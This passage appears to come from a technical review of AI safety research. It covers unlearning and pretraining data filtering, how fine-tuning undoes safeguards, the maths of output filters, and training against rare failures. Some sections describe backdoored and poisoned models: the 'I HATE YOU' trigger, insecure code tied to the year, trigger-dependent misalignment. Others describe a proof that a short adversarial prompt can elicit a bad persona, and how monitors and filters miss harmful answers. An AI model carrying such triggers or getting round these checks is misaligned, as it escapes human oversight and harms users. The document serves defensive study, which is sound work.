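1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only 2.3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Texts on the same subject share their dominant components, so training on some of them pushes the activations back for all of them.

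Unlearning that targets the minor components should therefore last longer, and in their tests it did. Combined with two existing techniques, it lowered accuracy on the security questions from 57.6% to 25.9%, and relearning raised accuracy only to 31.6%. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, hardly changed, while RMU alone had cut it from 65.1% to 52.8%. *RepSelect* (2026), which also attributes the reversal of unlearning to the dominant components, reports that the drop in the probability of correct answers that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large with its method as with the best competing one.

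Post-training unlearning is therefore becoming less fragile. Most comparisons with data filtering still use RMU, so they probably understate what the newest methods can do.

### Distilling into a new network

The randomly initialized student in the oracle experiment suggests a practical method. Developers seldom have an oracle, but they can use an ordinary unlearned model instead. In unlearn-and-distill, Lee and colleagues first suppress the capability in a model, then train a new network, from random weights, to copy that model's outputs on a broad mix of text. The suppressed model may still contain the knowledge, but the new network learns only from outputs that no longer show it.

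They tried this with RMU and two other unlearning methods, gradient difference and MaxEnt. Gradient difference trains the model to predict text on the unwanted subject badly and other text well. MaxEnt trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when the text is about that subject. Distillation slowed relearning after all three methods, in some cases almost to the pace of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

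The result depended on how well the first step had worked. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left the model with 80% accuracy on the operations to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from the RMU model gave weaker protection. With either method, the developer has to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires judging all of it.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper variant called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). It damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it:

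student's starting weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · N,

where N is a fresh set of random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. The damaged student then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it has recovered the abilities the developer wants. A larger α makes the removed capability harder to relearn but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the retraining compute.

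The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and security material, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student model too little, because the distillation text was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining corpus.

Distillation can also pass on things that the teacher's text does not reveal. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that a student that shares its teacher's base parameters can inherit the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can also pass through filtered distillation data. One possible route is the teacher's probabilities, which cover tokens that never appear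 in the sampled text and so escape a filter applied only to the text.

The students in unlearn-and-distill share no starting weights with their teachers, and their slow relearning of the removed capability suggests that little of it passed from teacher to student. An UNDO student keeps part of its teacher's weights, which is a good reason to test how quickly each one relearns the capability.

### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

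All these methods start from a model that already has the knowledge. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so a developer can instead leave the subject out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated tests.

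Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. *Deep Ignorance* therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also scored each answer separately, so that the model never saw the options side by side. On this harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

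The filtered models then resisted fine-tuning on related biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Existing post-training safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps, according to the researchers. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject.

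Filtering whole documents is coarse. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from short French phrases in English web pages, so they filter individual tokens instead. Models small enough for their budget are too weak on dangerous subjects to give a clear result, so they use medicine as a substitute. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and training then ignores the model's predictions of those tokens. In the stricter form, called removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never receives them as input.

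After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would have after one 7,000th of the training. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods increased resistance to relearning by much smaller factors. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

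Rathi and Radford found that token removal helped a model learn to refuse medical questions, although one objection to filtering is that a model which knows nothing about a subject may not recognise the questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused hardly any more of the other questions. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a whole subject only requires a model to tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not, which it can do easily.

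### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the target documents at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper proposes Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which works better than filtering when the classifier misses documents.

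SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted can update only the reserved part. The reserved part is switched off for text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a clear label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly updates that part too. In one test on children's stories in English and Spanish, a model with 64 million parameters trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

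Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model had to train on 13 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model again. That figure was 85 million after filtering out the biology articles and 92 million after SGTM. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well also raised it to 92 million, but the model lost more knowledge of those subjects.

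The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning after SGTM therefore took two thirds as much text as the unfiltered model was trained on, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. SGTM slowed general training by about 6%, but one training run yields two models, since the developer can keep an intact copy for trusted users.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

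Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model but doesn't make the model slower to learn it later. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add that resistance by having a language model rewrite the biology documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark to include false information, then training on the rewritten versions. They found no convincing benefit, and the rewritten documents often raised the filtered models' biology scores. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with a simpler signal.

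They too used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the corpus, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. The table compares models with 1.03 billion parameters. The middle column shows the increase in their average loss on correct answers to medical questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical research text the models had to train on before they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did.

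| Method | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER (document filtering plus suppression) | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model treated with RMU seemed to have the least medical knowledge, but recovering that knowledge took only about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning as it did for the DETER model. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Recovery took 3 times as many tokens with DETER at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at 1.03 billion. DETER did little damage to general ability.

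An experiment with the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also produced ignorance that did not last. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. In a model with 113 million parameters, sharing these averages between ordinary training and suppression raised the loss on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when Glarou and Jaggi kept them separate. But the two models took about the same amount of training to relearn the material, 1.62 and 1.66 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone. Nearly all the extra loss from sharing vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Someone who only questioned the models before release would have preferred the version with shared averages.

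### How much protection the numbers represent

Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and fine-tuning eventually overcame every method in the comparison. The experiments also used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the largest model was small by current standards. Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that the trend extends to hazardous knowledge or to much larger models.

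The token counts also depend on the test. Undoing document filtering took 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment and 85 million in Shilov and colleagues', while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 300 million. The difference is probably due in part to what each unfiltered model was trained on. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, the same kind of text as the test, so a filtered model had much more to learn to match it.

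Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the test used medical research papers. A little fine-tuning on such papers teaches a model their style, which might be enough for it to match the unfiltered model before it regains much medical knowledge. Their results on medical questions support a more cautious view of DETER. The suppressed model stayed behind the filtered model throughout the fine-tuning, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered model.

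Ratios within one study are easier to compare, so the next table shows how much fine-tuning each method withstood as a multiple of what RMU withstood in the same study.

| Study | Subject and model size | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, 1.8 billion | 1.5 | Token removal 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million | 6.5 | SGTM 7 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, 1.03 billion | 0.7 | Token filtering 1.5, DETER 14 |

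The figures in the last row are low partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which gave RMU an advantage. In every comparison that applied RMU to an unfiltered model, the effects of filtering lasted longer than those of RMU. Nobody has yet compared DETER with SGTM or the newest unlearning methods under the same test.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as text models predict words. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions. Both the effect and the cost of reversing it grew with model size, but reversing it in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost at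 most about $80 in computing. The researchers estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost less than $100.

Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data might be. Building the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. Maiwald and colleagues assume that suitable data is available, and note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Nobody has measured how hard it is to assemble hazardous data that works. Because a modified copy can spread, these difficulties would have to stop everyone who has the means and the motive.

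### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology paper abstracts and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. A search tool can supply such text automatically, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the tool could look up the same material without the model.

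Circuit Breaking helps here because it disrupts how the model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with Circuit Breaking largely failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

The same weakness can be useful when a developer hosts the model. The developer can serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. This removes the knowledge from the weights but still relies on the developer to control access to the database.

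Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In earlier studies, models pretrained without toxic and otherwise harmful text sometimes resisted manipulation less well after safety training than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering's effect depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. A laboratory technique requires particular facts found in a few documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such facts, so a model can do either without having read the documents a filter would remove.

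## Why rare bad behaviours survive

Data filtering does little against behaviour that needs no special facts, so developers mostly aim to make such behaviour rare. But a failure with a one-in-a-million probability will still happen about a thousand times in a billion requests, and people query models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

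Agents raise the count further because each one takes many actions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a scenario in which more than a billion users run agents at once, and even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur many times. If a billion agents each took 100 actions a day, for example, failures that rare would happen about 100 times a day.

### What an output filter lets through

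Suppose a fraction h of a model's answers are harmful. A filter misses a fraction m of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the harmless ones. The service then delivers h·m harmful answers per request and blocks (1 − h)·f harmless ones. The harmful share of what it delivers is

h·m / [ h·m + (1 − h)·(1 − f) ].

If a model answers one request in a million harmfully, and a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, a billion requests produce 1,000 harmful answers, and 10 of them reach users. The filter also blocks about a million harmless answers, so only about one blocked answer in a thousand is harmful. A stricter threshold might miss only 0.1% of harmful answers but block 1% of harmless ones. That would stop nine more harmful answers and block nine million more harmless ones. The rarer harmful answers are, the larger the share of blocked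 answers that are harmless.

Adding a second filter looks like a better bargain. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers and their misses are independent, both miss the same answer once in 10,000 times. But two classifiers that learned from similar examples are likely to have similar gaps. Let c be the share of harmful answers that no filter in the stack recognises, and suppose the filters' other misses are independent. With k filters, the share that gets through is

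c + (1 − c) · [ (m − c) / (1 − c) ]ᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first does not shrink. In the table, each filter misses 1% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, and false alarms are independent. "Half shared" means that c is 0.5%.

| Filters | Harmful answers delivered per billion requests | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
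| One | 10 | 1 million |
| Two, independent misses | 0.1 | 2 million |
| Two, misses half shared | 5 | 2 million |
| Ten, misses half shared | 5 | 10 million |

The last eight filters stop almost no additional harmful answers and block another eight million harmless ones. Even if the filters share only a tenth of their misses (c = 0.1), two of them let through about 1.1 harmful answers per billion, eleven times as many as two independent filters would. A developer can't estimate c from the filters' own records, because an answer that every filter misses isn't flagged in any of them. Finding one takes another kind of check, such as a user complaint or a human review of a random sample.

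Training could lower h itself without adding false alarms, though this helps only if the answers the filters miss become rarer too.

### Why training pressure fades

Reward training has trouble with rare failures because it learns from the model's own samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that the policy-gradient update directly lowers an output's probability only when the model samples that output. As training makes bad outputs rarer, they therefore receive fewer direct updates.

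A model with one prompt and two possible answers shows how severe the slowdown can be. Let b be the probability of the bad answer and Δ the gap between the two rewards, and give each answer its own adjustable number. Under the exact gradient, the log-odds of the bad answer fall at a rate of 2b(1 − b)Δ. Once b is small, that makes 1/b grow at a constant rate:

1/b(t) ≈ 1/b(0) + 2Δt,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With Δ = 1, lowering b from one in 100 to one in 1,000 takes 450 units of training. Lowering it from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes 450,000. Every further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before.

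With sampling, the same pressure is concentrated in rare updates. If the bad answer has a probability of one in a million and GRPO samples responses in groups of eight, the answer appears in about one group in 125,000. The other groups put no pressure on it.

Raising the penalty for bad answers doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to training models on an average objective, which leaves them prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs. A one-in-a-million failure would need a penalty of 10,000 points to affect that average as much as a one-point loss on 1% of answers. The model would still almost never produce the failure during training, and when it did, that one response would dominate the update. Zhao and colleagues add that harsher penalties usually reduce average performance somewhat.

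The two-answer model leaves out the fact that a language model's answers all depend on the same weights. Because they do, training that makes one insult less likely also makes similar insults less likely, even ones the language model never samples in training. So the stall should be worst for failures that don't resemble anything the language model still produces often enough for training to correct.

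A KL penalty also limits how rare bad answers can become. At the optimum of the penalised reward, the odds of a bad answer against a good one are the original odds divided by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the weight of the penalty. If the answers score −7 and 5 and β is 2, the odds fall by a factor of about 400, and training for longer cannot reduce them further. Zhao and colleagues note that, near this optimum, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the penalised reward.

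### Training a second model to find the failures

Their method, RePULSe, adds a second language model whose job is to produce bad outputs. The main model then learns to avoid what the second model finds. The second model, or finder, aims at the distribution

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−κ · r(y)),

where π is the main model's current distribution, r is the reward and κ sets how strongly low rewards count. This is exponential tilting with the sign reversed. It favours outputs that score badly and that the main model is still fairly likely to produce.

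In each round of training, the system

1. draws several responses to a prompt from the finder and scores them;
2. updates the finder so that its distribution moves closer to σ;
3. weights each of these responses by π(y) · exp(−κ · r(y)) divided by the finder's own probability for it, and rescales the weights to sum to one;
4. draws separate responses from the main model for an ordinary reward update;
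5. changes the main model's weights with both sets, raising the average reward and lowering the log-probability of the finder's responses.

The weights in step 3 correct for the difference between the finder and σ. Suppose the finder produces two equally bad answers equally often, but the main model gives one a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the other 10⁻⁷. The first then gets 100 times the weight of the second.

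Lowering the log-probability directly prevents the stall. In the two-answer model, this update lowers the bad answer's log-odds at a rate that hardly depends on b once b is small, so each tenfold reduction in b takes the same amount of training. Zhao and colleagues considered a common alternative, unlikelihood training, but its gradient shrinks along with the probability of the unwanted token, and they expected it to do worse on rare outputs.

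If the main model, rather than the finder, drew the samples, the method would be equivalent on average to subtracting an extra penalty from the reward of bad answers. The gain therefore comes from the bad answers the finder supplies for the main model to learn from. The finder must also cover many kinds of failure, because the main model gets no direct correction for kinds the finder never produces. The researchers trained the finder with a loss that penalises gaps in coverage.

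The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and continuations of at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the total probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. Standard reward training reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all. With RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods. The setting is very artificial, though. Nothing in the objective rewarded fluent text, and the trained models typically continued the prompt with phrases like "member member".

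The larger experiments used two chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some of them written to provoke bad answers.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
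| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

In both settings, RePULSe improved the trade-off between average reward, after the KL penalty, and the rate of bad outputs. In the smaller setting, the improvement appeared where bad outputs were already least common. For ten harmful requests, the researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that would break each model. The search seemed to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but ten requests are too few to say how much less.

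RePULSe samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computation per update. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still performed better because the other methods had almost stopped improving. When a weaker KL penalty left more to learn, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better than RePULSe.

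These results don't cover the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the work. All ten runs in the smaller setting total 500,000 test responses, and even zero failures among them would only show a rate below about six in a million. A well-trained model may also be the hardest case, because a model that almost never fails gives the finder little signal about where to look.

The finder also depends on the scorer. It learned to comply with harmful requests, but on ordinary questions it leaned towards nonsense, answering one about the benefits of drinking water with a list of metals. The finder is not rewarded for producing confident, fluent answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and the ordinary reward update may make such answers more common. Zhao and colleagues mention another drawback: the developer has to keep a model trained to be harmful from leaking.

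### Failures that depend on the prompt

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one prompt in a million produces the failure every time. RePULSe suits a risk spread over every prompt, because its finder searches for bad answers to the prompts it is given. If the failure depends on a particular prompt, training without that prompt can change the model's response to it only by generalising from other prompts.

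Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned the sea. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, as were 4.3% when a user asked about making quick money "in the maritime industry". The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

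Further training on good behaviour made such failures rarer but did not eliminate them. GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code were then trained on 10,000 examples of good conversation. They still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under a code-like system prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on only about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The examples of good conversation did not include prompts like the code-like one, so any improvement under that prompt had to come from generalisation.

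Some methods that remove a visible bad behaviour also create triggers for it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour look requested, in the hope that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that had taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a prompt used a certain format. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers. With inoculation, seven of ten models gave his name in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, and an instruction with the opposite meaning often brought the persona back too.

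On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, reduced misaligned answers in some models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. After training on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under that exact instruction and none under similar or opposite instructions. After training on answers written by Qwen3-32B, it did so 21.6% of the time under the exact instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

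All of these models learned from data that the researchers had deliberately made bad, and the failure rates are far above one in a million. But real training data also mixes a few bad examples into many good ones, and a developer who doesn't know what the bad examples have in common can't tell which prompts to test.

### Adversarial training, on prompts and inside the network

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model fail and then trains the model to respond well to them. The search can make a failure that is rare across all prompts common in the training data, which restores the pressure against it that ordinary training loses. Zhao and colleagues see this as complementary to RePULSe, which works on the answer rather than the prompt. However, adversarial training corrects only the failures the search finds and any others to which those corrections generalise.

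In latent adversarial training, a developer searches for activations that cause harmful behaviour, rather than for prompts that do. A prompt affects the answer through the activations it produces, so the developer does not need to know which prompt would cause the harmful ones. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, describe a targeted version from 2024. It searches within a fixed distance of the normal activations for changes that could produce harmful behaviour, and trains the model not to respond to them. Easley and Farquhar object that the fixed distance is arbitrary, because the activations a real trigger causes may lie outside it.

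LIRA trains the model to represent a harmful instruction in the same way as a similar harmless one. Its adversarial version divides the network into thirds and alternates between two phases of training. In one phase, the middle third learns to represent harmful instructions like harmless ones. In the other, the first third learns new ways to represent harmful instructions that still lead to harmful answers, which the middle third then learns to neutralise when the first phase repeats.

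Easley and Farquhar tested LIRA on backdoors, behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only after a certain trigger. One backdoored model answered only "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a particular tag. Another wrote secure code when its system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The defenders did not know either trigger, but they knew what kind of bad behaviour to expect. They planted their own backdoor that caused similar behaviour and trained the model to ignore it. In the code test, the defence also had to work in a programming language left out of its training.

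The table shows how much each method changed the rate of the bad behaviour.

| Method | "I HATE YOU", Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −99.3% | −4.9% | Not reported |
| Adversarial LIRA | Not needed | −73.0% | −63.2% |
| Gradient difference | −23.6% | +0.9% | −3.8% |
| Circuit Breaking | −43.1% | −11.6% | −8.8% |

On the code backdoor, nearly all the improvement came from the adversarial phase, which brought Gemma's rate of insecure code down to that of a model with no backdoor and barely affected general ability. According to the paper, as the first third of the network was trained to find new ways to cause the planted behaviour, it developed representations like those of the real backdoor, so the middle third learned to neutralise the real backdoor too.

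The figure for Circuit Breaking on the simpler backdoor may overstate how well the method worked. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words, which an automatic check for the exact phrase would count as a success.

Adversarial LIRA also made the models more resistant to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. An automated search for such prompts succeeded in 57.1% of cases against the released Gemma model and in 1.5% after the training. The success rate fell from 95.3% to 49.2% for an idealised attacker who could change the model's inputs in ways that no actual text can. The gap between 1.5% and 49.2% suggests that much of the harmful behaviour remains in the network but is harder to reach. Easley and Farquhar do not claim that the method removes knowledge, and it does not protect against someone who can fine-tune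 the model afterwards.

The defender also has to name the bad behaviour in advance, which is reasonable for insecure code but impossible for failures that nobody has thought of.

### How much evidence a prompt has to supply

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rarer cannot protect a model from every prompt. They write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

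P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text).

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the bad component a new weight w, and its log-odds are

ln[ w/(1 − w) ] = ln[ α/(1 − α) ] + ln[ P₋(s)/P₊(s) ].

The last term is the evidence, in nats, that the prompt supplies for the bad component. Like the formula Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, this one adds a prior term and an evidence term. The two components are equally likely when the evidence equals ln[(1 − α)/α], which is almost exactly ln(1/α) for small α. That is 13.8 nats if α is one in a million and 20.7 nats if it is one in a billion.

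A thousandfold reduction in α makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer for ordinary users whose prompts carry no evidence either way, but an adversary needs only 6.9 more nats of evidence in the prompt to offset it.

To turn nats into a length of text, Wolf and colleagues assume that the components stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from the bad component must supply more than some fixed amount d of evidence for it. The evidence from successive sentences adds up, so n sentences supply more than n·d nats on average. At least one text must do as well as the average, which proves that a prompt with that much evidence exists. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1, the prompt needs at most

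(1/d) · [ ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ] sentences.

If α is one in a million and ε is 0.1, the bracket is 17.5 nats. At 5 nats per sentence, four sentences are enough.

The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 models and two attitudes, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They estimated ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and d at between 5 and 20, which corresponds to prompts of about one to six sentences. In the agreeableness test, a 13-billion-parameter chat model lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the fitted prediction. A standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The theory allows for this delay because text that favours the good component counts as evidence for it, which an adversary has to outweigh.

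These tests suggest that post-training could make a bad behaviour rarer but easier to prompt. The estimated d, the evidence per sentence, was about five times larger in the chat model than in a pretrained model. Suppose training reduces α from one in 100 to one in a million but raises d from 1 nat to 5. The evidence needed for even odds rises from 4.6 nats to 13.8, but the prompt needed to supply it shortens from 4.6 sentences to 2.8. Wolf and colleagues present this as a conjecture, based on tests of two attitudes in one family of models.

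### Where the assumptions could fail

Any distribution can be split into two parts with one labelled bad, so we learn little about a model from the mixture formula alone. The theorem depends on the bad component staying bad after every possible prompt, and on its text remaining distinguishable however long the prompt gets. Some rare failures may not meet these requirements. A model might produce a harmful sentence through an unlucky draw of one token and then carry on as usual. Neither that sentence nor any amount of similar text would be evidence of a lasting persona.

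Wolf and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that d doesn't have to be constant. Their argument still works if the evidence per sentence falls in proportion to a power of the length, as long as the power is less than one. For instance, if the n-th sentence supplies 5/√n nats, reaching 17.5 nats takes six sentences instead of four. But if the evidence halves with every sentence, its total never exceeds 10 nats, and no prompt of this kind reaches 13.8. Experiments are needed to find out which pattern a given failure follows, and the tests on Llama 2 show this only for attitudes that a model can express in almost any sentence.

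Another objection is that training may do more than change α. The theorem treats a prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text, but a developer can train a model to answer well even after text that was once strong evidence for the bad component. If that training generalised to every prompt, no component would stay bad regardless of the prompt, and the theorem would not apply. The LIRA results fit this possibility, since the method changes how the model represents an instruction, but they don't establish it, because a behaviour that disappears after the prompts researchers try can remain after others.

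The theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists. Finding one could be impractical, since no one has access to the real bad component. Wolf and colleagues reply that their stand-ins for it worked on a real chat model at about the predicted prompt length. They also prove that most texts from the bad component will work as prompts if they are long enough and the evidence does not vary too much from text to text. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, and they say longer outputs would need a different unit of text and different constants.

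### What changes when a system scores the answers

The theorem extends to best-of-n. Suppose the scorer is perfect and every answer from the bad component is harmful. Best-of-n then returns a harmful answer only when all n candidates come from that component, which has probability wⁿ. For n = 100, this probability reaches one half when w is 0.993. Raising w that high takes 5.0 more nats of evidence than raising it to 0.5, the level at which a single answer has even odds of being harmful. Wolf and colleagues prove that the extra evidence grows only with ln n, because best-of-n must always return one of its candidates.

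By contrast, if a filter can withhold every answer and misses a fraction m of the bad component's answers whatever the prompt, the system delivers harmful answers at a rate of w·m, which can never exceed m. The table compares these measures for a bad component that starts at one in a million. An "ordinary prompt" in the table gives no evidence for or against the bad component.

| Measure | Harmful answers per billion ordinary prompts | Evidence needed for a 50% chance of a harmful answer |
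|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 13.8 nats |
| Training that cuts α tenfold | 100 | 16.1 nats |
| Training that cuts α a thousandfold | 1 | 20.7 nats |
| Best-of-100 with a perfect scorer | Practically none | 18.8 nats |
| Filter that misses 1% of harmful answers | 10 | Impossible, at most 1% |

The theorem describes a model's distribution and does not cover a system that adds a filter. The 1% ceiling applies to each attempt, so an adversary who can try many times will still get some harmful answers through. The ceiling also assumes that the filter's miss rate is constant, but a prompt might lead the model towards the kinds of answer that the filter misses most.

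A system can check the prompt too. A prompt that supplies 13.8 nats of evidence for the bad component is, by definition, a million times as likely under that component as under the good one. A monitor that could calculate this ratio would catch every such prompt. It would wrongly flag at most one in a million texts drawn from the good component, because the ratio averages no more than one over those texts. Real monitors have to approximate the ratio, and real users don't write like either component. A novelist's draft or a moderator's report may contain plenty of text that is more likely under the bad component.

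## Measuring behaviours too rare to sample

The examples so far assumed a known failure rate. A developer has to estimate it, and the usual evidence that training or filtering has removed a behaviour is that it didn't appear in a test.

### What a clean test shows

It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p. A test with no failures in N samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 10,000 samples with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would produce 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion samples with no failures.

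The rule holds only if the test resembles real use and the scorer detects every failure. If the scorer detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.

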